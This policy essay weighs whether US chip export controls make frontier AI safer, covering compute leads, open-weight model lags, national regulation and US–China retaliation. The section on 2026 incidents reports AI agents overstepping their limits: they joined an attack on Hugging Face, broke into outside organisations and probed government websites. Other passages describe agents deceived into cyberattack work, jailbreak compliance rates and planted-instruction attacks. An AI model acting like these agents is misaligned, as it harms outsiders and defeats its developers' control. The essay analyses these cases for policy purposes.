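In a February 2026 policy revision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Supporters of chip controls can cite this as a developer's statement that it needs a lead before it will stop. But the competitor could be OpenAI or Google, and export controls don't give Anthropic a lead over either. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if China were five years behind, Anthropic's lead over another American company might still be too small to meet its condition for pausing.

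### Competition at home

The compute behind the national lead is also split among rival companies. In early 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and China as a whole about 15 per cent. The United States as a whole had a 5 to 1 advantage over China. But if China put two-thirds of its compute into one national project, Google, the best-supplied company, would have an advantage of only 1.5 to 1 over that project. If each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months, the lead from compute alone would fall from seven and a half months to less than two. China has not yet pooled its chips in this way.

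A company that slows down alone also cannot tell whether its rivals are being equally careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Anthropic's delay, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and calls for shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, but acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

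A leader can also use its position to go faster. The United States has been ahead throughout the chip controls, and its companies have accelerated. Amodei says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, but concedes that it "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others both to copy its safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race towards superintelligence. Officials can also treat a lead as something to protect. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. Others argue that a lead of about that size gives the United States time to be careful.

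Supporters reply that a lead at least makes slowing down possible. If Chinese and American models were equally good, any American pause would put China in front, and few governments would accept that. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would therefore protect the lead with chip controls, better security against model theft and measures against distillation.

The reply is convincing for pauses of several months or more. For shorter pauses, the evidence from 2026 counts against it, since OpenAI stopped training twice that year while American rivals were close behind. Its August announcement does not mention China. A national lead may have made these decisions easier to defend in Washington, but there is little evidence that it caused them.

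### What caution costs

Many safety measures do not require a halt. Scott Alexander's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of complying with laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic risks. Two organisations that already run such tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. Training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add roughly 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for future rules on outside audits and chip location.

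With an American compute advantage of 10 to 1, a 2 per cent cost reduces the ratio to about 9.8. At 3.25 months per doubling, that shortens the lead by three days. Alexander instead equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would make the loss three to six days. He cites calculations by the Institute for Progress that unrestricted sales of one advanced Nvidia chip could reduce the American advantage to about 2 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by seven and a half months. Alexander concludes that anyone who opposes safety rules for fear of losing to China should worry far more about chip exports.

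His estimate covers modest laws, and the precautions that OpenAI adopted in 2026 are more burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's internal activity and actions for signs of misconduct, uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If all of a developer's work required 20 per cent more compute, the developer would lose about 26 days by the same conversion. The real loss should be smaller because the monitoring does not cover everything, though moving research to more secure systems caused further delays. A six-month lead is ample for precautions on this scale. Anthropic's delay did not alarm investors either. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

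Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

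## Does denying chips keep dangerous capabilities out of weakly governed states?

Chip controls might keep dangerous AI away from governments that would handle it badly, even if the leading states never slowed down. They can do this while a state has to train the model itself, but they do much less once another developer has published a model of similar ability, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. The best models that anyone can download are now about four to seven months behind the frontier.

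### Four cases that the argument merges

Here, a state is weakly governed if its government cannot or will not stop AI on its territory from causing serious harm. This definition covers governments with very different faults, as well as one group of users that does not need a government.

Some governments lack the staff, laws or technical knowledge to supervise a frontier developer. The main danger in those countries is an accident, such as a company losing control of a model it had tested badly. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Qi Haotian writes that many developing countries lack the regulatory and enforcement capacity to respond even to AI-assisted cybercrime.

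Other governments could supervise AI well enough but would use it to do harm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discussed the United Arab Emirates in an interview with 80,000 Hours after reports that the country would receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. The UAE bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. Its government is not weak in the ordinary sense, and better regulators would not remove the danger that it would misuse AI.

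A government might also let a model leak. Thieves could copy the weights from a poorly guarded data centre, or a company could publish them without anyone in authority considering the consequences. The resulting harm might occur in another country.

Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can download a model or open an account with an American company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. The group did not need advanced chips of its own.

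### Why running a model takes so little compute

A developer trains a model once, and anyone who has the weights can then run it. If N is the number of parameters a model uses at a time and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6ND, and running compute ≈ 2N for each token read or written.

Attempting a cyberattack with an open-weight model can take far less compute than training the model. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, so running it takes about 4.4 × 10^10 operations per token. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt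 to break into a simulated company network. An attempt of that length with Qwen3-235B would take about a millionth of the compute used to train it. Long inputs and inefficient use of chips would raise that fraction, but it would still be tiny.

Training this model on 1,000 H100s would take about eight weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, but eight H100s have enough memory to run it. Larger models need more chips to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte to one byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 to 35 H100s, which would have cost roughly $600,000 to $1.1 million in 2025. Few individuals could pay that, but any government or successful criminal gang could.

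A single developer that publishes its model's weights can supply the model to every state that lacks the chips to train one. Chan (2026) reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. To save compute, Chinese developers build models that use only some of their parameters at a time and store them at lower precision. To the extent that American controls encouraged this work, they have made capable models easier to run in countries with few chips.

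### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

| Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, combining many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
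| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, combining several benchmarks | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

For each day in the period it studied, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, since an open model could count as caught up even if its estimated score was still lower. Requiring a higher score raises the average lag to six months. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

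AISI's short tasks range from problems for technically trained novices to ones for experts with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the American models of four months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. On the longer attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks, none of which had active defenders.

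A model that is only months behind can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. On a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did on about 20. It completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have had less help from those models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the offensive work.

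Models behind the frontier can already have dangerous capabilities. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Export controls restrict how much compute a state has, but the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. If it falls by a factor g each year, a state with a fraction f of the compute that the first developer used can reproduce the result after

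t = log(1/f) ÷ log(g) years.

A state with a hundredth of the compute originally needed for a capability would have to wait about four years to reach it if the requirement fell threefold each year, or two years if it fell tenfold each year.

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold figure, and Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch AI's index after training with 3.3 × 10^24. The compute needed to match GPT-4's score therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Other pairs of models suggest much faster progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same in January 2026 as xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025, with about an eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute. However, Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than that level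 of ability required. Distillation can also make progress look faster, because a later model can need less compute when it has a stronger one to copy.

The cost of using a capability changes differently from the cost of training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. AISI compared prices for pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the comparable American model, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and its American counterpart cost $15.17. The gaps, about 45-fold and 2.5-fold, differ too much to give a reliable yearly rate of change. The prices also include each company's profit or loss on its service.

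The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The fall in training compute matters to a state that wants to train its own model, and the slower estimate, a fall by a factor of about three each year, is the safer assumption for judging when it could succeed. A state content to download a model can ignore training compute and wait for someone else to release one.

### Using the delay to adapt

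Toner bases her case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this fall in cost. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which always requires a great deal of compute, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. To keep a fixed capability out of reach permanently, governments would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute. She compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors would have to watch every landowner and would still fail.

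The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a frontier model but a poor one for running a published model.

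Toner therefore treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare. Companies that run power grids and hospitals could improve their security, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this period, as long as governments use it to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), adding that restrictions block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

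Four to seven months is enough to repair many known software flaws but not to build vaccine factories or replace old hospital computers. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if progress is very fast. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI that escapes human control, because they have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. She thinks chip controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but are much more realistic as a way to limit how many developers can build frontier training clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

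Governments can also lengthen the interval by restricting access to closed models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 1 July, it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards. Such an order can keep closed models from criminals and foreign governments that own no chips, but it does not affect weights already downloaded. Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute moot. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that this was premature for the most serious capabilities.

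### What a shortage of chips still prevents

A state with few chips can run a published model, but only a limited number of copies at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A government that wanted 100,000 AI agents working continuously on weapons research or military planning would compete for scarce hardware. Chip controls could force it to use fewer agents, weaker models or expensive smuggled chips.

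For some harmful uses, though, a small supply of chips is enough. Suppose a government wanted to read 10,000 tokens of text a day from each of 50 million people. With a model like Qwen3-235B, this would take about 250 H100s at full speed, and perhaps 1,000 in practice. Analysing everyone's phone calls and video would take many times more. Controls would therefore have to be very tight to prevent text surveillance, but looser ones might still prevent surveillance of calls and video.

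Cyberattacks are also cheap. At AISI's prices, 10,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state denied chips could pay either sum, and could rent the service if it had too few chips to run the models itself. Cost would be a bigger obstacle if each attack on a well-defended target took thousands of attempts, or if only the newest closed models could carry out such attacks.

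Denying chips works best against a state that cannot supervise its developers, because a company without enough chips cannot train a frontier model there and then lose control of it. But few such states have developers with the money to train one. Denial would matter more there if training costs fell quickly or if the United States allowed very large clusters in countries with weak regulators.

Denying chips to a government that would misuse AI itself limits the scale of that misuse and delays the government's access to the best models. This is a real benefit if the danger is a military or police force run largely by AI, but it offers little protection where a few copies of an older model would be enough to cause the harm.

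Denying a state chips can prevent leaks only by keeping frontier models out of that state. A country that never trains or hosts such a model has no weights to leak, so controls on large data centres abroad help prevent leaks. But the most important releases so far have been deliberate ones by Chinese companies, and chip controls have delayed those releases without stopping them.

Export controls have almost no direct effect on criminals. Criminals may get new open-weight models later if the controls slow the Chinese developers that publish them. By the conversion used earlier, halving China's compute would add about three months to its lag. But American developers also publish weights, so criminals could still download American models even if Chinese releases stopped completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, only five points below the Qwen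 model that Alibaba had released two weeks earlier.

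## Do the states that hold the compute govern frontier AI more safely?

Export controls leave most frontier compute in the United States, so the safety argument depends on American rules and developers being better than the alternatives. The leading American developers document and test their models more thoroughly than Chinese ones. But American law requires less of them than European law does, and Chinese regulators have clearer powers to stop a public release.

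### What each government requires

The table compares governments on whether they impose binding duties on frontier developers, require pre-release tests and incident reports, protect model weights, provide for independent scrutiny, and can stop a deployment.

| Jurisdiction | Law and status, December 2026 | Tests before release | Incident reports | Security of weights | Independent scrutiny | Power to stop a deployment |
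|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general frontier law; bill pending | Voluntary | No general duty | No general duty | Government tests, by agreement | Export-control orders |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Developer publishes its own assessments | To the state | Developer must describe its measures | No duty | No specific power |
| New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Close to California's | To the state | Close to California's | No duty | No specific power |
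| Illinois | Enacted 2026 | Close to California's | To the state | Close to California's | Annual outside audit | No specific power |
| European Union | Model duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developer must evaluate | To the EU's AI Office | Required for the largest models | Commission can run its own evaluation | Commission can restrict or recall |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | Voluntary | No duty | No duty | Government tests, by agreement | No specific power |
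| South Korea | In force since January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year | Risk assessment for the largest models | Developer must monitor incidents | No specific duty | Ministry can investigate | Ministry can order corrections |
| Japan | In force since 2025, without penalties | No duty | No duty | No duty | Government can investigate and advise | No specific power |
| China | Several rules in force for public services | Security assessment and registration | Under general cybersecurity rules | Under general data rules | Regulators review public services | Suspension, delisting, loss of licence |
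| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No frontier law | No duty | No duty | Conditions on American chip licences | No duty | No specific power |

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the debate in early December. President Trump's executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to new models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

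The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for most federal testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate models before release. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, objects that the June order does not explain how the responsible agencies will find the staff and money for such work.

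State laws fill part of the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. California's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. New York's legislature negotiated amendments that, according to KPMG, bring its law close to California's. Illinois also requires annual outside audits.

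These laws mostly make developers write down and follow their own rules. None lets an official refuse a release, and enforcement depends heavily on each state's attorney general. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, while California lets employees sue over retaliation.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors is now rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the new version would let stricter state laws stand and would require audits when AI systems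 help to build new models with little human involvement.

### Stopping a model without a safety law

The US government has nevertheless stopped a deployment. The export-control order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models took effect within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

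This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in restoring its service. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A government that can act within hours is useful in an emergency, but a power over foreign access is a poor substitute for a safety law because it does not cover training runs or models that American employees use inside the company.

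### Rules in the other allied states

The European Union has the most demanding law of any allied jurisdiction. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

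However, Europe has little of the compute and no frontier developer. Its law affects American companies mainly because they want to sell there, and it has much less power over models they keep for internal use.

Britain relies on expertise more than law. AISI has tested many leading models before release, but it needs the developers' consent and cannot delay a launch. South Korea requires risk assessments for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan asks companies to cooperate with the government, but its law sets no penalties.

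The Gulf states have AI strategies and ethical guidelines but impose no binding duties on frontier developers. State-backed investors own or finance much of their AI industry, which gives their governments influence over it but does not provide independent regulation. The United States sets most of the enforceable security requirements for their large clusters, as conditions for receiving chips.

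All these states fall far short of what Belfield, an advocate of controlled chip exports, envisaged in 2024. He expected that developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs and later need its approval, and that a model's release would eventually depend on independent tests. The United States has since withdrawn the federal notification duty he was building on. He also proposes that a state should have certified frontier regulation before it can import chips, a condition the United States itself might not meet.

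Belfield also wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. At that level, a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable foreign intelligence service. Companies disclose little about how they protect model weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much security has improved. Poor security would weaken the case for concentrating compute, because a thief who copies the weights does not need the cluster that produced them.

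### What China regulates

China has more binding AI rules than the United States, but they cover different risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the Chinese rules. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. It must also label AI-generated content, keep records of its training data, and make its models refuse certain requests. A national technical standard is officially voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge the assessments. Rules in force since July 2026 cover services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction, such as AI companions.

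Penalties include suspension of a service, removal from app stores, loss of a licence and imprisonment. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, the maximum under China's personal data law. An American regulator would need new legislation to get comparable powers over models in general.

But these assessments mostly cover content, privacy and public order. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as a loss of control over a model, or sets out how to assess them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses such dangers and suggests that national standards will follow, but for now it is only guidance. The rules on generative AI also exempt research that does not provide a service to the public, so a Chinese company can train and test a dangerous model internally without the assessment.

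### How the companies compare

Some developers do more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using their own weights for the indicators.

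On a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The three Chinese companies scored 0.88 (Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai), 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud) and 0.47 (DeepSeek). Mistral came last with 0.33, although it is based in the European Union.

Converting the letter grades for each domain into numbers shows where the national difference comes from:

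| Domain | Average of five American companies | Average of three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The gap between American and Chinese companies almost disappears in the current harms domain, which covers performance on safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military work. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher in it than Meta and xAI. The American advantage is much larger in domains where companies earn their grades by publishing policies and test results. Chinese companies may test less, or they may test without publishing, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Companies also get credit on one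 indicator for answering the institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer it.

The gap in risk assessment still matters because a developer near the frontier should be able to show that it has looked for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers found almost no evidence of this from the Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish tests for these capabilities and let outsiders run some as well.

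Even these three fall well short of the standard the safety argument depends on. The reviewers judged that none had a credible plan for controlling far more capable systems. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause. Chip controls also protect xAI's access to compute as much as Anthropic's. xAI runs some of the world's largest AI data centres, but it scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

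Some Chinese safety work takes place outside the companies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes cooperation on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework closely resembles those of American developers and shows that Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously, but no company has to follow it.

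### What official tests of Chinese models show

CAISI's evaluations are the most cited official evidence on Chinese models, but most of them measure capability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas in April 2026, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. It performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and scored about 200 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A 200-point gap would mean roughly threefold higher odds of solving a task on the scale in a later CAISI report, where 400 points is a tenfold difference.

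An eight-month lag is no evidence that DeepSeek is careless. If anything, a weaker model is less dangerous when its developer makes a mistake.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July came closer to measuring safety. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks, but the American models ran without theirs, so the results cannot show whose safeguards work better.

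An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, compared the safeguards on DeepSeek's models with those on American ones. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. This is the strongest official evidence that Chinese developers protect their models less well, but it covers only one company's models, which are now more than a year old. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a determined user could remove even stronger safeguards.

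CAISI has an interest in the outcome because it belongs to the department that writes the chip controls and works under an administration that wants American AI to lead. That doesn't justify dismissing its measurements. Carnegie Mellon University developed one of the two main tests used on Kimi K3 and made it public, so others can repeat that part. AISI's involvement adds some assurance, though Britain is one of the allied states whose record is in question. A joint test with a Chinese institute, covering models from both countries with their safeguards switched on, would be more informative.

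### The incidents of 2026

The worst known accidents with AI agents in 2026 happened at the American companies that score best. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the probable attackers until four days later. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack.

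On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, although the cases went back to April. It announced a fourth case in September. OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites.

Most of these failures occurred before or apart from any public release, when most of the laws in the table have the least effect. Before the Hugging Face attack, the Future of Life Institute had noted that external testing of an OpenAI model finished only after the company had been using it widely internally. California's reporting requirement is also narrow. Most parts of its definition of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it is unclear whether the law covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

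No comparable intrusion by a Chinese developer's agents is publicly known. The closest case in the Future of Life Institute's evidence is an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, and the reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly. Chinese developers are likely to have fewer such accidents because they have less compute, so they can run fewer agents, and because their models are worse at breaking into networks.

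Weaker disclosure would also explain the difference. If Chinese developers had five serious incidents in a year and each had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none would become public is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. An attack on an outside organisation is harder to hide than a failure in a laboratory because the victim may report it, as Hugging Face did. Yet Anthropic's first cases did not become public for about three months.

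We therefore cannot rank the two countries' safety from the known incidents. The incidents do show that the leading American developers have lost control of agents in ways that harmed outsiders. Chinese developers will face the same problem as their models improve, probably with less published testing and less outside help. Supporters of chip controls can reasonably count that as a reason to delay Chinese progress, but improving American practice is at least as urgent because the most capable agents are American.

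### Accidents, state abuse and political freedom

People who say the United States would handle advanced AI better than China may be thinking of accidents, abuse by the state, or political freedom. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. The European Union has strong rules against accidents, but its best-known developer has the lowest safety score. China could use its licensing powers to stop a dangerous release, but it also uses them to censor what models say about politics. The UAE could become a careful operator of AI data centres without giving its citizens any more freedom.

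The comparison on state abuse favours democracies, though less clearly than their defenders suggest. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract over its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its government in public. But the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military work. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its AI and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. American officials allege that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek support the Chinese military. Zhipu and Alibaba deny this.

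The US Constitution protects Americans from their government more than it protects people in countries where that government uses force. A European or Japanese supporter of concentrated compute may prefer American power to Chinese power and still want guarantees that American law does not give foreigners.

Political freedom provides some safety from accidents. The Future of Life Institute relied on investigative journalists to learn about practices that companies had not disclosed, and families in the United States have sued developers over deaths that they blame on chatbots. Employees can take concerns to legislators, and Anthropic could publicly dispute an order from its own government. Journalists, courts and dissenting employees in China have much less freedom to challenge companies or the government. These checks usually work after something has gone wrong, so they are most useful while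 accidents are still small enough to learn from.

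## Have the controls intensified the US–China race and damaged trust?

Better American regulation would not be enough if chip controls made China rush its own AI development or left the two governments unable to agree on limits. Critics say the controls have done both. China has answered several American rules with its own restrictions and spent heavily on domestic chips. But it has kept talking to the United States about AI, and its push for self-sufficiency began well before October 2022.

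### How to recognise a worse race or lower trust

A race intensifies when competitors spend more, test less before each release, and build separate supply chains so that neither can hold the other back. Trust is harder to observe because officials can praise a relationship they privately doubt. Its visible signs are how often governments meet, whether they retaliate, and whether they keep their agreements.

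Critics expect each tightening of the controls to bring retaliation, fewer talks and more Chinese spending on chips, and relaxation to reverse some of these effects. Supporters expect Chinese spending to grow whatever the United States does. They also expect talks to continue, because China wants the controls relaxed.

| American step | Chinese response | Next high-level contact |
|---|---|---|
| First chip rule, October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Presidents met in November 2022 |
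| Tighter limits, October 2023 | Export licensing for graphite, three days later | Presidents agreed in November 2023 to hold AI talks |
| Memory and equipment rule, December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day later | Trade talks in May 2025, under a new US president |
| Rule on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Broad rare-earth controls, ten days later | Presidents agreed a truce in October 2025 |
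| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | Instruction to companies to hold off buying | Summit in Beijing, May 2026 |
| Rule on rented compute, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | Presidents met three days later |

The middle column fits the critics' prediction and the last column fits the supporters'. When Beijing has broken off official talks in recent years, it has usually cited Taiwan. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited the island, and arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales there. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), thinks export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan".

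### Retaliation with minerals

China's responses have become more damaging to the United States. In September 2025, Washington extended its sanctions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on its blacklist. China's Commerce Ministry promised to defend its interests, according to UOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025). On 9 October, the ministry announced new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment.

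Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that some of these controls would have covered goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. A ministry spokesman described the controls partly as a response to the September rule. American export law had also given China a model it could copy, since it too covered foreign products and applied a 50 per cent test to subsidiaries.

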